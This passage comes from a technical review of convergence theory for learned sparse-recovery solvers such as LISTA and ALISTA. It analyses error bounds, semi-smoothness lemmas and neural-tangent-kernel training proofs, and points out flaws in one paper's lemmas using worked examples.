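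- Where x* is non-zero, the new error is at most the leakage plus θₜ. Each error leaks into at most s − 1 other non-zero entries, so the leakage adds up to at most (s − 1)νEₜ. The thresholds add at most sνEₜ.

Together these give Eₜ₊₁ = (2s − 1)νEₜ. The bound shrinks at every layer if (2s − 1)ν < 1, which is the same as s < (1 + 1/ν)/2. Noise adds a fixed amount to each threshold, and the full result is

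‖xₜ − x*‖ ≤ sB((2s − 1)ν)ᵗ + Cσ.

Here σ is an upper bound on ‖ε‖₁, and C is 2s times the largest entry of W in absolute value, divided by 1 − (2s − 1)ν.

The convergence rate depends heavily on sparsity. With ν = 0.1 and three non-zero entries, the noise-free bound halves at every layer, so 16 layers divide it by about 65,000. With five, each layer reduces the bound by only 10%, and 16 layers leave almost a fifth of its starting value. With six, the theorem gives no guarantee.

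The noise term can also be large. Suppose there are three non-zero entries, none above 1 in size, and each of 250 measurements is off by 0.01. Then σ = 2.5. Since wᵢᵀmᵢ = 1, some entry of W must be at least 1/√250 in size, which makes Cσ at least 1.9. Always returning zero would give an error of at most √3, about 1.7. The solver's actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not prove this here.

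Chen and colleagues also analysed a variant, LISTA-CPSS, in which a growing share of the largest entries skips the shrinkage. The designer sets this share by hand. If at least r correct non-zero entries skip the shrinkage at some layer, the factor for that layer falls from (2s − 1)ν to (2s − 1 − r)ν. In the example with three non-zero entries, exempting one of them lowers the factor from 0.5 to 0.4.

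### Weights from a formula and weights from training

The weights in this proof come from a formula, as *Optimization Guarantees of Unfolded ISTA and ADMM Networks With Smooth Soft Thresholding* points out, so the theorem does not show that training would find them. The paper then turns to proofs about training itself.

The same proof works with W = M, which satisfies wᵢᵀmᵢ = 1, if ν becomes the largest |mᵢᵀmⱼ|. This gives a hand-designed algorithm that converges at a linear rate on sufficiently sparse signals. ISTA uses the same threshold at every step. As Chen and colleagues explain, a large λ makes it fast but biased, while a small λ makes it accurate but slow, at a rate of 1/t until the set of non-zero entries settles. Starting with a high threshold and lowering it geometrically avoids this trade-off, and Chen and colleagues note that earlier work in compressed sensing had studied such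 schedules. The theorem therefore shows how a network of this form can beat ISTA, but not what learning contributes.

Chen and colleagues concluded from experiments that training can find weights of the kind the theorem describes. They trained 16-layer networks on a random 250 × 500 matrix, with each entry of x* non-zero with probability 0.1. Without noise, the error on 1,000 test signals fell exponentially from layer to layer.

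These signals lie well outside the theorem's assumptions, though. The matrix WᵀM has 500 ones on its diagonal but a rank of at most 250, so ν must be at least 1/√499, or about 0.045. The condition on s then allows at most 11 non-zero entries, while the test signals had about 50. The experiment shows a trained network converging at a linear rate outside those assumptions, which is useful to LISTA users but does not test the bound.

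A second experiment used patches of natural images, which are not exactly sparse and so do not meet the assumptions. LISTA-CPSS still gave the best reconstructions of the five methods compared, beating plain LISTA by 0.08 to 0.4 decibels.

### Computing the matrix and learning only scalars

If the proof requires only that W have low coherence, a designer can compute W from M before seeing any data. In *ALISTA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) do this by minimising the sum of the squared entries of WᵀM, subject to wᵢᵀmᵢ = 1. When the rows of M are linearly independent, wᵢ is (MMᵀ)⁻¹mᵢ, rescaled to meet the constraint. Training then fits only a step size γₜ and a threshold for each layer. For 16 layers and a 250 × 500 matrix, this reduces the number of learned parameters from about two million to 32. In experiments, these networks were about as accurate as fully learned ones.

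The accompanying theorem assumes no noise and replaces Wₜ with γₜW. The own-entry error no longer cancels completely, and the factor per layer becomes

|1 − γₜ| + γₜ(2s − 1)ν,

which is below 1 for every γₜ between 0 and 2/(1 + (2s − 1)ν). The factor is smallest at γₜ = 1, but Liu and colleagues point out that this need not be the best choice for a network with few layers. The theorem also assumes the matrix with the smallest possible maximum product, while the computed matrix minimises a sum of squares. To apply the bound to the computed matrix, one should measure its largest |wᵢᵀmⱼ| and use that in place of ν.

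Liu and colleagues also proved that, with high probability over random signals, no weights can converge faster than linearly if they produce no false positives and satisfy a further condition that keeps WᵀM away from the identity. This lower bound on the error has the same form as the upper bound but very different constants. For three non-zero entries and weights like those above, the lower bound allows the error to shrink more than 27-fold per layer, whereas the upper bound in the earlier example guarantees a halving.

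ALISTA uses the same scalars for every signal, so training can only fit them to the average case. The proof requires θₜ to be large enough for the worst permitted signal, but a much lower threshold could work for a signal that the solver has nearly recovered. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) used a small recurrent network to choose both scalars separately for each signal. This improved reconstruction, more so as the number of measurements fell relative to the size of the signal.

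### When the target is the LASSO minimiser

All these theorems concern recovery of x*. If true signals are unavailable for training, a designer can train on the LASSO objective instead, which requires different weights. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) examines this case.

Training could produce ISTA itself, so the best T-layer network has an average objective no higher than ISTA's after T steps. As T grows, ISTA's average objective tends to the minimum, so the best network's must too. This is another existence argument, and it assumes without proof that training finds the best network at every depth.

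They then show how little freedom a late layer has. Suppose a layer with matrix W and threshold τλ leaves every LASSO solution unchanged, as it must if the network is to stay there. Take the input y = mⱼ + e, where e is small and perpendicular to mⱼ. For 0 < λ < 1, its LASSO solution has the single non-zero entry 1 − λ, in position j. The residual y − Mx is then λmⱼ + e, so the entry stays fixed only if

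wⱼᵀ(λmⱼ + e) = τλ.

This has to hold for every small e perpendicular to mⱼ, so wⱼ must point along mⱼ. Since mⱼ has length 1, wⱼ = τmⱼ. The whole matrix is therefore τM, and the layer is an ISTA step with only the step size τ left to learn.

Ablin and colleagues extend this to the limit of deep networks, assuming that the layer parameters converge and that the outputs converge uniformly to LASSO solutions over inputs scaled so that the largest |mᵢᵀy| is 1. The result does not constrain the early layers. They also trained a 40-layer LISTA, and its last layers approached ISTA steps, as predicted.

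The thresholds also depend on the choice of target. A network that recovers x* must let its thresholds go to zero, while one that minimises the LASSO objective must keep each threshold equal to λ times the step size. ALISTA's computed matrix is generally not a multiple of M, and in the experiments of *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* ALISTA failed to converge when trained on the LASSO objective. This is consistent with its linear rate under supervised training, which *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) also reports, because the target in supervised training is x* rather than the LASSO minimiser.

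Learned step sizes can still help considerably. If the non-zero entries of the current and next points lie in a set S, the relevant smoothness constant is the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM restricted to S. For a large Gaussian matrix with twice as many columns as rows and a tenth of the positions in S, the formula of Ablin and colleagues gives about 0.36β. The safe step is then 2.8/β, above the general cap of 2/β. An algorithm that uses such steps must check that the new point stays within S and take an ordinary ISTA step if it does not.

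Ablin and colleagues prove convergence for a version with this check, but calculating the constant for every set S takes a lot of computation. Their network, SLISTA, learns one step size per layer instead and omits the check. It performed best when λ was large and the solutions were very sparse. With a small λ, the step sizes could not increase much, and LISTA did better.

### Do trained networks satisfy the conditions?

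Song and colleagues checked how often trained LISTA-CPSS networks violate the conditions of the 2018 theorem, both with the same weights at every step and with separate weights for each step. They found frequent violations in both settings. With shared weights, the conditions often failed in early steps but held in later ones. They concluded that these violations contradict the convergence-rate analysis of Chen and colleagues.

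Unlike the original, their version of the conditions requires the signs of xₜ to match those of x* at every step. In the 2018 paper, sign agreement appears only in the proof that the two matrices must be linked, where it follows from convergence in late layers. The linear bound does not need it. In the example with ν = 0.1, three non-zero entries and B = 1, the first threshold is 0.3. If the true entries are 1, 1 and 0.1, the smallest entry's value before thresholding is at most 0.3, so the first layer sets it to zero. Its sign is then wrong, but the theorem still holds. From the fifth step onwards the total error is below 0.1, so the sign must be right.

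Given the theorem, we would therefore expect disagreement at early steps and agreement at later ones. The test results with shared weights seem to fit this pattern. With shared weights, the products wᵢᵀmⱼ are identical at every step, so only the signs can account for a difference between early and late steps.

Song and colleagues also change the coherence condition, printing it as wᵢᵀmⱼ > 1 for i ≠ j. The theorem instead requires these products to be at most ν in absolute value, and its condition on s keeps ν below 1/3. Weights that satisfy the theorem would therefore fail the printed condition for every pair i ≠ j. This may be a misprint, but the reported violations are hard to interpret without knowing which inequality the test used.

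It also matters which model was tested. Elsewhere in the paper, Song and colleagues adapt LISTA-CPSS to least squares without a sparsity penalty and train it on the objective instead of on known solutions. One such network failed when they changed the matrix. They do not say whether the violation test used an adapted network. If it did, the theorem's assumptions about sparse signals were already unmet. Such a problem also has many minimisers, which can differ in sign, so a solver could reach the minimum and still fail the sign test.

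The theorem is that some weights achieve the linear rate, so even a clear finding that other weights violate the conditions would not refute it. Violations would also not show that the trained network converges more slowly, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if every wᵢᵀmᵢ is 0.9 instead of 1, the 2018 condition fails at every entry, but ALISTA's theorem still gives an error bound that shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per layer in the example with three non-zero entries. The experiments with about 50 non-zero entries are further evidence that a linear rate is possible when the assumptions fail.

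Chen and colleagues proved that the original LISTA can converge only if its thresholds and the mismatch between its two matrices tend to zero with depth. In a trained 16-layer network, they found that both fell towards zero with depth. Measurements from 16 layers cannot establish a limit, but large values in the last layers would have suggested that the network violated this condition.

Violations do mean that nobody can quote the theorem's rate for a trained network without further work. Sometimes the proof can supply a bound from the trained weights themselves. For each layer, let δₜ be the largest |1 − wᵢᵀmᵢ| and νₜ the largest |wᵢᵀmⱼ| with i ≠ j. Without noise, and as long as θₜ is at least νₜEₜ, the earlier argument gives

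Eₜ₊₁ = (δₜ + (s − 1)νₜ)Eₜ + sθₜ.

With s = 3, δₜ = νₜ = 0.1 and θₜ = 0.1Eₜ, the bound falls by 40% at layer t. A designer can run this recursion through all T layers to see whether the final bound is useful.

The weak point is the condition on θₜ. *Sparse Coding with Gated Learned ISTA* describes LISTA as tending to learn thresholds large enough to prevent false positives. Chen and colleagues more cautiously accept that trained thresholds may let through some false positives, although these entries are small compared with the correct ones. Once a false positive appears, its error spreads to other entries, and the recursion no longer bounds the total error.

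## Bounding how the solution moves when the weights move

The sparse-recovery theorems show that good weights exist. Proving that training reaches them requires knowing how a single training step changes the solver's output. The training loss depends on the weights only through the final point X_T, so the proof needs a bound on how far X_T can move when the weights change slightly. Papers on learned optimisers call such a bound semi-smoothness, a term with two other meanings in neighbouring fields.

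### Three meanings of semi-smoothness

In nonsmooth analysis, the study of functions with kinks, semismoothness is a local property that Robert Mifflin introduced in 1977. It requires a function's slopes near a point to agree with its change from that point. More exactly, a function G that is Lipschitz continuous near x is semismooth at x if, for every generalised derivative V of G at x + h, Vh matches the directional derivative of G at x along h, up to an error that shrinks faster than ‖h‖. The absolute value function is semismooth at zero, because its slope at h is the sign of h, and sign(h)·h = |h|. The function x² sin(1/x), set to zero at x = 0, is not semismooth there, because its slope keeps swinging between about −1 and 1 as x approaches zero. Semismoothness justifies Newton-type methods for equations with kinks, and networks of ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0), always have it.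 But it involves no constants, so it cannot limit how far an output moves.

The meaning in deep-learning theory comes from Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They wanted a substitute for β-smoothness, which fails for ReLU networks because the gradient jumps at each kink. They proved that, for wide networks near their random initial weights, the training loss F satisfies with high probability

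F(W + W′) ≤ F(W) + ⟨∇F(W), W′⟩ + A‖W′‖√F(W) + B‖W′‖².

With n training inputs, L layers of width m and d outputs, B is of order nL²m/d, and A is √(nm log m/d) times a polynomial in L. Ordinary smoothness would allow only the term in ‖W′‖². A single ReLU unit shows why the extra term is needed. Let its output be max(w, 0) and its target −y, with y > 0, and let the loss be F(w) = ½(max(w, 0) + y)². Just to the left of zero, the gradient is zero and F = ½y². Moving from there to w′ > 0 raises the loss by yw′ + ½w′², and for small enough w′, yw′ exceeds any fixed multiple of w′². Since y = √(2F), yw′ equals √2·w′√F, which has the form of the extra term and vanishes as the fit becomes perfect. Allen-Zhu and colleagues add that this term matters less relative to the quadratic one as the width grows.

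Song and colleagues use the word for a bound on the output itself:

‖change in X_T‖ ≤ constant × ‖change in the weights‖.

The bound contains no gradient. It means that X_T is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, as long as the weights' norms stay below fixed limits. The important quantity is the Lipschitz constant.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose a training step changes the weight matrix of layer ℓ by ΔW_ℓ, and the points and step sizes along the solver's path by ΔXₜ and ΔPₜ. The bounded-weight assumption is that the norm of layer ℓ's matrix is at most λ_ℓ before and after the change. Let Θ be the product of the λ_ℓ over all L layers, and let ω be the sum of ‖ΔW_ℓ‖/λ_ℓ, which measures the relative change in the weights.

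The derivation in Song and colleagues' Lemma 4.2 begins by bounding the points. With D(P) for the diagonal matrix of step sizes and Y for the stacked measurements of all training problems, one solver step is

Xₜ = (I − D(Pₜ)MᵀM/β) Xₜ₋₁ + D(Pₜ)MᵀY/β.

Suppose the matrix in brackets never lengthens a vector. Since the step sizes are below 2, each step then adds at most 2‖MᵀY‖/β to the length, so

‖Xₜ‖ ≤ ‖X₀‖ + (2t/β)‖MᵀY‖.

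Next come the step sizes. The network's input, the point and its gradient, moves by at most 1 + β times as far as the point does. Layer ℓ magnifies differences by at most λ_ℓ, ReLU does not magnify them, and the slope of 2σ never exceeds ½. Adding the direct effect of the new weights gives

‖ΔPₜ‖ ≤ ½Θ(1 + β)‖ΔXₜ₋₁‖ + ½Θ(‖Xₜ₋₁‖ + ‖∇F(Xₜ₋₁)‖)ω,

where ‖ΔPₜ‖ is the largest change in any one step size.

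Now subtract the solver step with the old weights from the step with the new ones. The previous difference ΔXₜ₋₁ carries over, again without growing if the bracketed matrix does not lengthen vectors. The change in step sizes multiplies MᵀMXₜ₋₁/β and MᵀY/β. Together these have length at most Φₜ = ‖X₀‖ + ((2t − 1)/β)‖MᵀY‖, by the bound on the points. Hence

‖ΔXₜ‖ ≤ ‖ΔXₜ₋₁‖ + Φₜ‖ΔPₜ‖ ≤ aₜ‖ΔXₜ₋₁‖ + bₜω,

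with aₜ = 1 + ½(1 + β)ΘΦₜ. The other coefficient, bₜ, is ½ΘΦₜ times an upper bound on ‖Xₜ₋₁‖ + ‖∇F(Xₜ₋₁)‖. Both solvers start at the same X₀, so repeating the inequality from the first step gives

‖ΔXₜ‖ ≤ (bₜ + aₜbₜ₋₁ + aₜaₜ₋₁bₜ₋₂ + … + aₜaₜ₋₁⋯a₂b₁) ω.

The lemma as printed leaves out the term bₜ. Without it, the bound would be zero at t = 1, even though the first step depends on the weights.

The growth comes from the products. A change that enters at step s passes through every later step, and in the proof, each of those steps can magnify it by a factor above 1. Song and colleagues describe the result as scaling like e^(LT), where e is the number by which they multiply the random initial weights, rather than 2.718. For three layers, with T = 20 and e = 50 as in one of their experiments, e^(LT) is about 10¹⁰². Even this understates the bound, because Φₜ grows in proportion to t, so the product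 grows like a factorial, faster than any fixed number to the power T.

Song and colleagues call the scaling consistent with results for other deep architectures and cite Allen-Zhu and colleagues, but the main technical achievement of the cited paper was to avoid exponential growth with depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that multiplying the norms of the layers gives a factor of about 2 per layer, or about a million for 20 layers. They avoided this by using the randomness of the initial weights. At the scale they chose, a random layer followed by ReLU roughly preserves the length of its input, because the layer doubles the squared length and ReLU removes half of it. For weights near such a starting point, they proved that a change in the weights moves the output of each hidden layer by at most a constant times L^1.5 times the size of the change, where L is the number of layers. For 20 layers,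 L^1.5 is about 89.

This argument is harder to apply to an unrolled solver because it relies on fresh random weights in every layer, while the solver, like a recurrent network, uses the same weights at all T steps. Allen-Zhu and colleagues treated recurrent networks in a separate paper, whose proof took 80 pages instead of 30. Multiplying the initial weights by a large e also stops them from preserving lengths.

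### A step that fails for unequal step sizes

The derivation twice assumes that the matrix I − D(P)MᵀM/β does not lengthen vectors. Song and colleagues state this as Lemma A.1, which says the matrix's norm is strictly below 1 whenever all step sizes lie between 0 and 2. The norm cannot be strictly below 1 in their setting, because M has more columns than rows, so some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = 0 and the matrix leaves v unchanged. The norm is exactly 1 when all the step sizes are equal, but it can be larger when they differ.

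For β = 1, M = (1, 1)/√2 and P = (0.1, 1.9), the matrix I − D(P)MᵀM/β has rows (0.95, −0.05) and (−0.95, 0.05), and its norm is about 1.35. The proof of Lemma A.1 evaluates vᵀ(I − D(P)MᵀM/β)v only at the eigenvectors v of MᵀM, where its values are 0 and 1. Those values would determine the norm if the matrix were symmetric with the same eigenvectors, but unequal step sizes generally make it asymmetric.

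The lengthening does not worsen the objective. If Y = 0 and the solver starts at (0.95, −0.05), one step takes it to (0.905, −0.905). This point is 35% further from the origin, but Mx is zero there, so the solver has reached the minimum exactly, at a point on the line of solutions other than the origin.

A repair is straightforward. The norm is at most 3, because the identity contributes 1 and D(P)MᵀM/β at most 2. A little more care brings this down to √2. Write H = MᵀM/β, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and split the result as

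(I − D(P)H)v = (I − H)v + (I − D(P))Hv.

The entries of I − D(P) lie between −1 and 1, so the length is at most ‖(I − H)v‖ + ‖Hv‖. The squares of these two lengths sum to at most ‖v‖², so the lengths sum to at most √2‖v‖. The example approaches this bound as P approaches (0, 2). In the recursion, the 1 in aₜ becomes √2, which makes little difference when Θ is large.

Applying √2 at every step would make the bound on the points exponential in t, but the descent inequality avoids this. Since the objective never rises, the residual MXₜ − Y never becomes longer than its starting value r₀. Each step therefore moves the point by at most 2‖r₀‖/√β, and

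‖Xₜ‖ ≤ ‖X₀‖ + (2t/√β)‖r₀‖.

The growth is linear in t, as in the original, with a slightly different constant. Setting Y = 0 also shows that applying n of these matrices in a row lengthens a vector by a factor of at most 1 + 2n, so an occasional growth of 35% cannot compound. After 100 steps this bound is 201, whereas multiplying the bounds for the individual matrices would give 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

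### The bound on a solver with one weight

The one-weight solver from the opening section shows how loose the lemma is. It minimises ½(x − 1)² from x₀ = 0 with β = 2 and step size σ(w·gradient). Because every quantity is a scalar, Lemma A.1 holds and is not needed below.

Let dₜ be the derivative of xₜ with respect to w, at w = 0. The sum worked out in the opening section for three steps extends to any t:

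dₜ = ½dₜ₋₁ − 4⁻ᵗ, which gives dₜ = 4⁻ᵗ − 2⁻ᵗ.

The sensitivity is −0.25 after one step, −0.19 after two and about −0.001 after ten. It tends to zero because every w leads to the same solution.

Suppose the weight in the lemma ranges between −1 and 1, so that λ = 1. Then Φₜ = t − ½, aₜ = 1.5t + 0.25 and bₜ = ½(t − ½)(3t − 2). The bound is 0.25 after one step, which is exact once the missing term is restored. It is 3.8 after two steps and about 3.8 × 10⁸ after ten. At the tenth step, the solver halves an earlier change, while the bound multiplies it by 15.25. After 100 steps, the number used in Song and colleagues' main experiments, the bound is roughly 10¹⁷⁶. Their summary of the constants gives this sum as order tλ^(Lt), which would be only linear in t for λ = 1.

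Only a little of the excess comes from covering every weight between −1 and 1. At w = 1, the true sensitivity after ten steps is still only about 0.005. For tiny changes around w = 0, the lemma also allows λ to shrink towards zero. Every aₜ is then 1, and the bound falls to 486, which is still about half a million times too large.

Song and colleagues call their relaxation "non-loose", partly because they say the sigmoid is not Lipschitz continuous. However, the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so it is Lipschitz continuous, and their own bound on ΔPₜ relies on this slope limit.

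Much of the excess enters where the proof splits the gradient into MᵀMX and MᵀY and adds their lengths. Near a solution the two almost cancel. Keeping them together gives

ΔXₜ = (I − D(Pₜ′)MᵀM/β) ΔXₜ₋₁ − D(ΔPₜ)∇F(Xₜ₋₁)/β,

where Pₜ′ contains the step sizes under the new weights. The change in step sizes now multiplies the gradient, whose length is at most √β‖r₀‖ throughout the run. The growing Φₜ disappears. For the one-weight solver, aₜ is then at most 1.75 and bₜ at most 0.25, which gives a bound of about 90 after ten steps. This uses only the fact that the objective does not rise.

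### Using contraction

A better bound has to use the fact that later steps shrink earlier changes. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, study solvers whose step is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some ρ < 1. Their parameters w are usually settings of the problem being solved, but the calculation also applies to a solver's weights. Differentiating xₜ₊₁ = A(xₜ, w) gives

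dₜ₊₁ = Bₜdₜ + Cₜ,

where Bₜ is the derivative of the step with respect to the point, and Cₜ is the direct effect of w. Contraction ensures that ‖Bₜ‖ ≤ ρ. Let eₜ be the distance from xₜ to the solution, and εₜ the distance from dₜ to the derivative of the solution. Under further smoothness conditions, εₜ₊₁ ≤ ρεₜ + Γeₜ for a constant Γ, and unrolling this yields

εₜ ≤ ρᵗε₀ + tρᵗ⁻¹Γe₀.

The recursion has the same form as the one behind Lemma 4.2, but its multiplier is below 1. For the one-weight solver, the solution does not depend on w, so εₜ is the size of dₜ, which starts at zero. The direct effect is at most ¼eₜ², and hence at most ¼eₜ, so we can take Γ = ¼. For weights between −1 and 1, ρ is about 0.93, and the bound after ten steps is 1.3.

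*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) unrolls a similar recursion for any step that magnifies joint changes in the point and the parameters by at most C. The final point then moves by at most C + C² + … + C^(T+1) times the change in the parameters. This sum grows exponentially with T if C > 1, equals T + 1 if C = 1, and stays below C/(1 − C) if C < 1. For the one-weight solver, C is about 0.95 and the sum is about 8.

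| Argument | Bound after ten steps, for weights between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Lemma 4.2 of Song and colleagues | 3.8 × 10⁸ |
| The same, with the gradient kept whole | 90 |
| Joint Lipschitz constant (Shen and colleagues) | 8 |
| Contraction in the point (Mehmood and colleagues) | 1.3 |
| True sensitivity at w = 1 | 0.005 |
| True sensitivity at w = 0 | 0.001 |

Even with contraction, the sensitivity can grow before it shrinks. The factor tρᵗ⁻¹ rises until t is about 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, which corresponds to gradient descent on a problem with β/μ = 100, it peaks at about 37 near step 100, which is where a solver trained for 100 steps would stop. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022), by Scieur and colleagues, showed that such a rise can actually occur for gradient descent on quadratic objectives. A large step size makes the derivative converge quickly in the end, but its error may first grow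 for an arbitrarily long time. With a smaller step size, the error falls from the start, but more slowly. Mehmood and colleagues also point out that a momentum step is not in general a contraction in the ordinary norm, even when repeated steps converge.

The least-squares problems of Song and colleagues also violate the contraction assumption, because they have infinitely many solutions and the weights influence which one the solver reaches. For example, if M = (1, 1), y = 1 and the solver starts at zero with fixed step sizes p₁ and p₂, every move is a multiple of (p₁, p₂), so the solver ends at (p₁, p₂)/(p₁ + p₂). At p₁ = p₂ = 1, the derivative of the first coordinate with respect to p₁ is ¼, and it remains ¼ however long the solver runs.

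However, the training loss depends only on the residual MX_T − Y, which does contract. If the output layer keeps every step size between ε and 2 − ε, each step multiplies the residual's norm by at most 1 − εβ₀/β, where β₀ is again the smallest eigenvalue of MMᵀ. The gradient then decays geometrically, and the part of aₜ that comes from the network decays with it, so the network's contributions no longer accumulate without limit. By the product bound above, the remaining matrices add at most linear growth between successive contributions.

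How much contraction helps depends on the conditioning. With the earlier estimate of 0.0038 for β₀/β, the slowest part of the residual keeps 68% of its length after 100 steps, even if every step size is 1, so contraction would improve a worst-case bound only slightly over those steps. A finer argument could treat the fast directions separately, but the learned step sizes mix directions, which complicates the algebra.

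### Newer smoothness conditions

Recent work on ordinary networks has tried to remove the bounded-weight assumption. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025) derives bounds layer by layer in which a polynomial in the weight norms replaces the fixed constant. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, give an explicit version for feedforward networks. If N(W) is the output of an L-layer network for a given input, then

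|N(W₂) − N(W₁)| ≤ C‖W₂ − W₁‖ × (a polynomial of degree L − 1 in ‖W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖).

The change in the network's gradient has a similar bound, with degree 2L − 2. Mu and Klabjan call this double polynomial smoothness because the bound depends on the norms at both endpoints. It holds for any two sets of weights, however far apart, so there is no need to show beforehand that the weights stay bounded during training. Instead, the designer lowers the learning rate as the weights grow.

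They contrast their result with earlier conditions such as (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which allows the curvature to grow in proportion to the gradient norm. They write that researchers usually check such conditions by experiment and have proved them only for special kinds of network.

The new bound does not directly cover the solver of Song and colleagues. It requires smooth activation functions such as tanh or softplus, while their hidden layers use ReLU. Their solver also multiplies the network's output by a gradient at every step, which a feedforward network does not do. A designer could change the activation function and try to extend the proof, but the dependence on depth would remain a problem. For an L-layer network, Mu and Klabjan guarantee that the smallest squared gradient norm over K training steps is at most of order 1/K^(1/L). If unrolling the network for T steps replaced L with LT,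 the exponent for L = 3 and T = 100 would be 1/300. Halving the bound would then take 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, times as many training steps.

Mu and Klabjan leave open whether the dependence on depth is fundamental, though their experiments suggest it may be for the broad class of models their proof covers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with nearly the same weights in every layer, so adding layers did not add parameters. Deeper networks trained more slowly, except that the two-layer network's loss fell quickly and then levelled off above the rest. An unrolled solver also reuses its weights, but each of its steps starts from a gradient step that reduces the objective. Polynomials in the weight norms cannot capture that reduction, and the one-weight example suggests that it accounts for most of the gap between Lemma 4.2 and the true sensitivity.

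For a particular model, one can run the recursion for dₜ alongside the solver to measure the sensitivity instead of bounding it. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as forward-mode differentiation, which does not require storing earlier steps. The measurement is exact at the current weights and on the problems tested. A proof about training needs a bound that holds at all the weights training passes through, which requires first showing how far the weights can move.

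## From bounded weights to a proof that training succeeds

How far the weights move during training depends on how quickly the loss falls. Once the loss is close to zero, its gradient is small and the weights almost stop. But a proof that the loss falls usually assumes the weights have not moved far. Neural tangent kernel (NTK) analysis deals with this circularity by proving both claims together, one training step at a time. At NeurIPS 2025, Song and colleagues presented such a proof for a learned optimiser.

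### Neural tangent kernel analysis

Take any model with weights w, and let z(w) be the vector of its outputs on all the training inputs. If the targets are y, the residual is r = z(w) − y and the loss is ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. If the step is small, the outputs change by about −ηJJᵀr, so

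rₖ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηK)rₖ, where K = JJᵀ.

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its (i, j) entry is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j, which measures how much a step that corrects one output also moves the other. The recursion has the same form as the one for gradient descent on least squares, with J in place of M.

Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of K. If κ is positive and η is small enough, each training step multiplies the norm of the residual by at most about 1 − ηκ. The PL inequality leads to the same conclusion, since the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr and ‖Jᵀr‖² = rᵀKr ≥ κ‖r‖², which is the PL inequality with μ = κ. For κ to be positive, the model must have at least as many weights as outputs, which is one reason NTK proofs concern very wide networks.

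Unlike M, the matrix J changes during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, shows how to allow for this in the limit of infinitely small steps. K may change freely as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above some fixed κ, and the residual at time t is then at most e^(−κt) times its initial length. If the largest eigenvalue stays below κ_max, the weights move at a speed of at most √κ_max‖r‖. Adding this up over all time gives

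distance moved ≤ (√κ_max/κ)‖r(0)‖.

The weights therefore travel a finite distance even if training never stops. Suppose K keeps its good eigenvalues while the weights stay within a distance R of their starting point. If the bound above is smaller than R, the weights never reach the edge of that region, so the bound holds for ever. Zhao calls this argument a bootstrap.

Width makes the bootstrap easier. Zhao compares widening a network to multiplying its outputs by a large number α. The eigenvalues of K grow by a factor of α², so for the same initial residual, the bound on the distance falls by a factor of α. But the network's internal features hardly change. As Zhao notes, the theory can explain why wide networks fit their training data quickly, but not how a network forms new internal representations. In this regime, a learned optimiser mostly learns how to combine the random functions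 of the point and the gradient that it started with.

### What the theorem states

Song and colleagues apply this method to the solver with capped step sizes, using the same least-squares problems as before. The outputs that training must correct are the entries of MX_T − Y. The hidden layers start at random values and the output layer at zero, so the untrained model is gradient descent. The first training step changes only the output layer, because the derivatives for the hidden layers are multiplied by the output weights, which are still zero.

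The main quantity in the theorem, α₀, describes the last hidden layer before training. At inner step T, this layer turns the inputs for each coordinate into a vector, and α₀ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are these vectors. If α₀ is positive, no column is a linear combination of the others, so the output layer can adjust every coordinate's step size independently. A positive α₀ requires the hidden layer to have at least as many units as the total number of coordinates. In the main experiment, ten problems with 512 unknowns each give 5,120 coordinates, and the layer has 5,120 units.

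The theorem requires α₀ to exceed four lower bounds. Together they are meant to ensure that, throughout training:

- no weight matrix moves further than a fixed allowance, which Song and colleagues set to 1;
- the smallest singular value described above never falls below α₀/2;
- the progress that the proof can count on outweighs any harm from the other changes in the weights.

The learning rate must also stay below two limits. Song and colleagues propose to meet the conditions on α₀ by multiplying the random hidden weights by a number e ≥ 1, although this also raises the bounds that α₀ has to exceed. Under these conditions, the theorem states that

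F(Wᵏ) ≤ (1 − 4η(β₀²/β²)δ₄α₀²)ᵏ F(W⁰),

where F(Wᵏ) is the training loss after k training steps. The loss tends to zero at a linear rate in k, with T fixed.

The number δ₄ is a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope. If the sigmoid's input is large in magnitude, its output is close to 0 or 1 and barely changes when the weights change. The proof bounds that input by δ₃Θ and sets δ₄ = σ(δ₃Θ)(1 − σ(δ₃Θ)), where Θ is the product of the layers' norm bounds and δ₃ grows in proportion to T.

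The last line of the proof contains δ₄², but the printed theorem has δ₄. The square is correct because the slope enters twice, once in the derivative of the loss, which determines how far the output weights move, and again in the response of the step sizes to that movement. This is confirmed by one of the limits on the learning rate, which keeps 4η(β₀²/β²)δ₄²α₀² below 1. With δ₄ instead, the same expression could be 4 or more, which would make the printed factor negative.

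For the one-weight solver with |w| ≤ 1 and T = 3, δ₃Θ = 7 and δ₄ is about 0.0009, so the rate the proof supports is about 1,100 times slower than the printed one. At T = 100, δ₄ is about 10⁻¹²⁹. In this example, the sigmoid's true input never exceeds 1 in size, so its slope never falls below 0.19. The bound is pessimistic because δ₃ grows with T while the solver's actual gradient shrinks.

### Keeping the weights bounded

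The lemmas behind the theorem assume that each layer's norm stays below a fixed number. Song and colleagues remove this assumption by induction on the training step k. They first set each layer's norm bound to its initial norm plus the allowance, which fixes all the constants in the lemmas. One lemma then bounds each layer's gradient by A‖MX_T − Y‖, where A depends on the norm bounds, T and the training problems.

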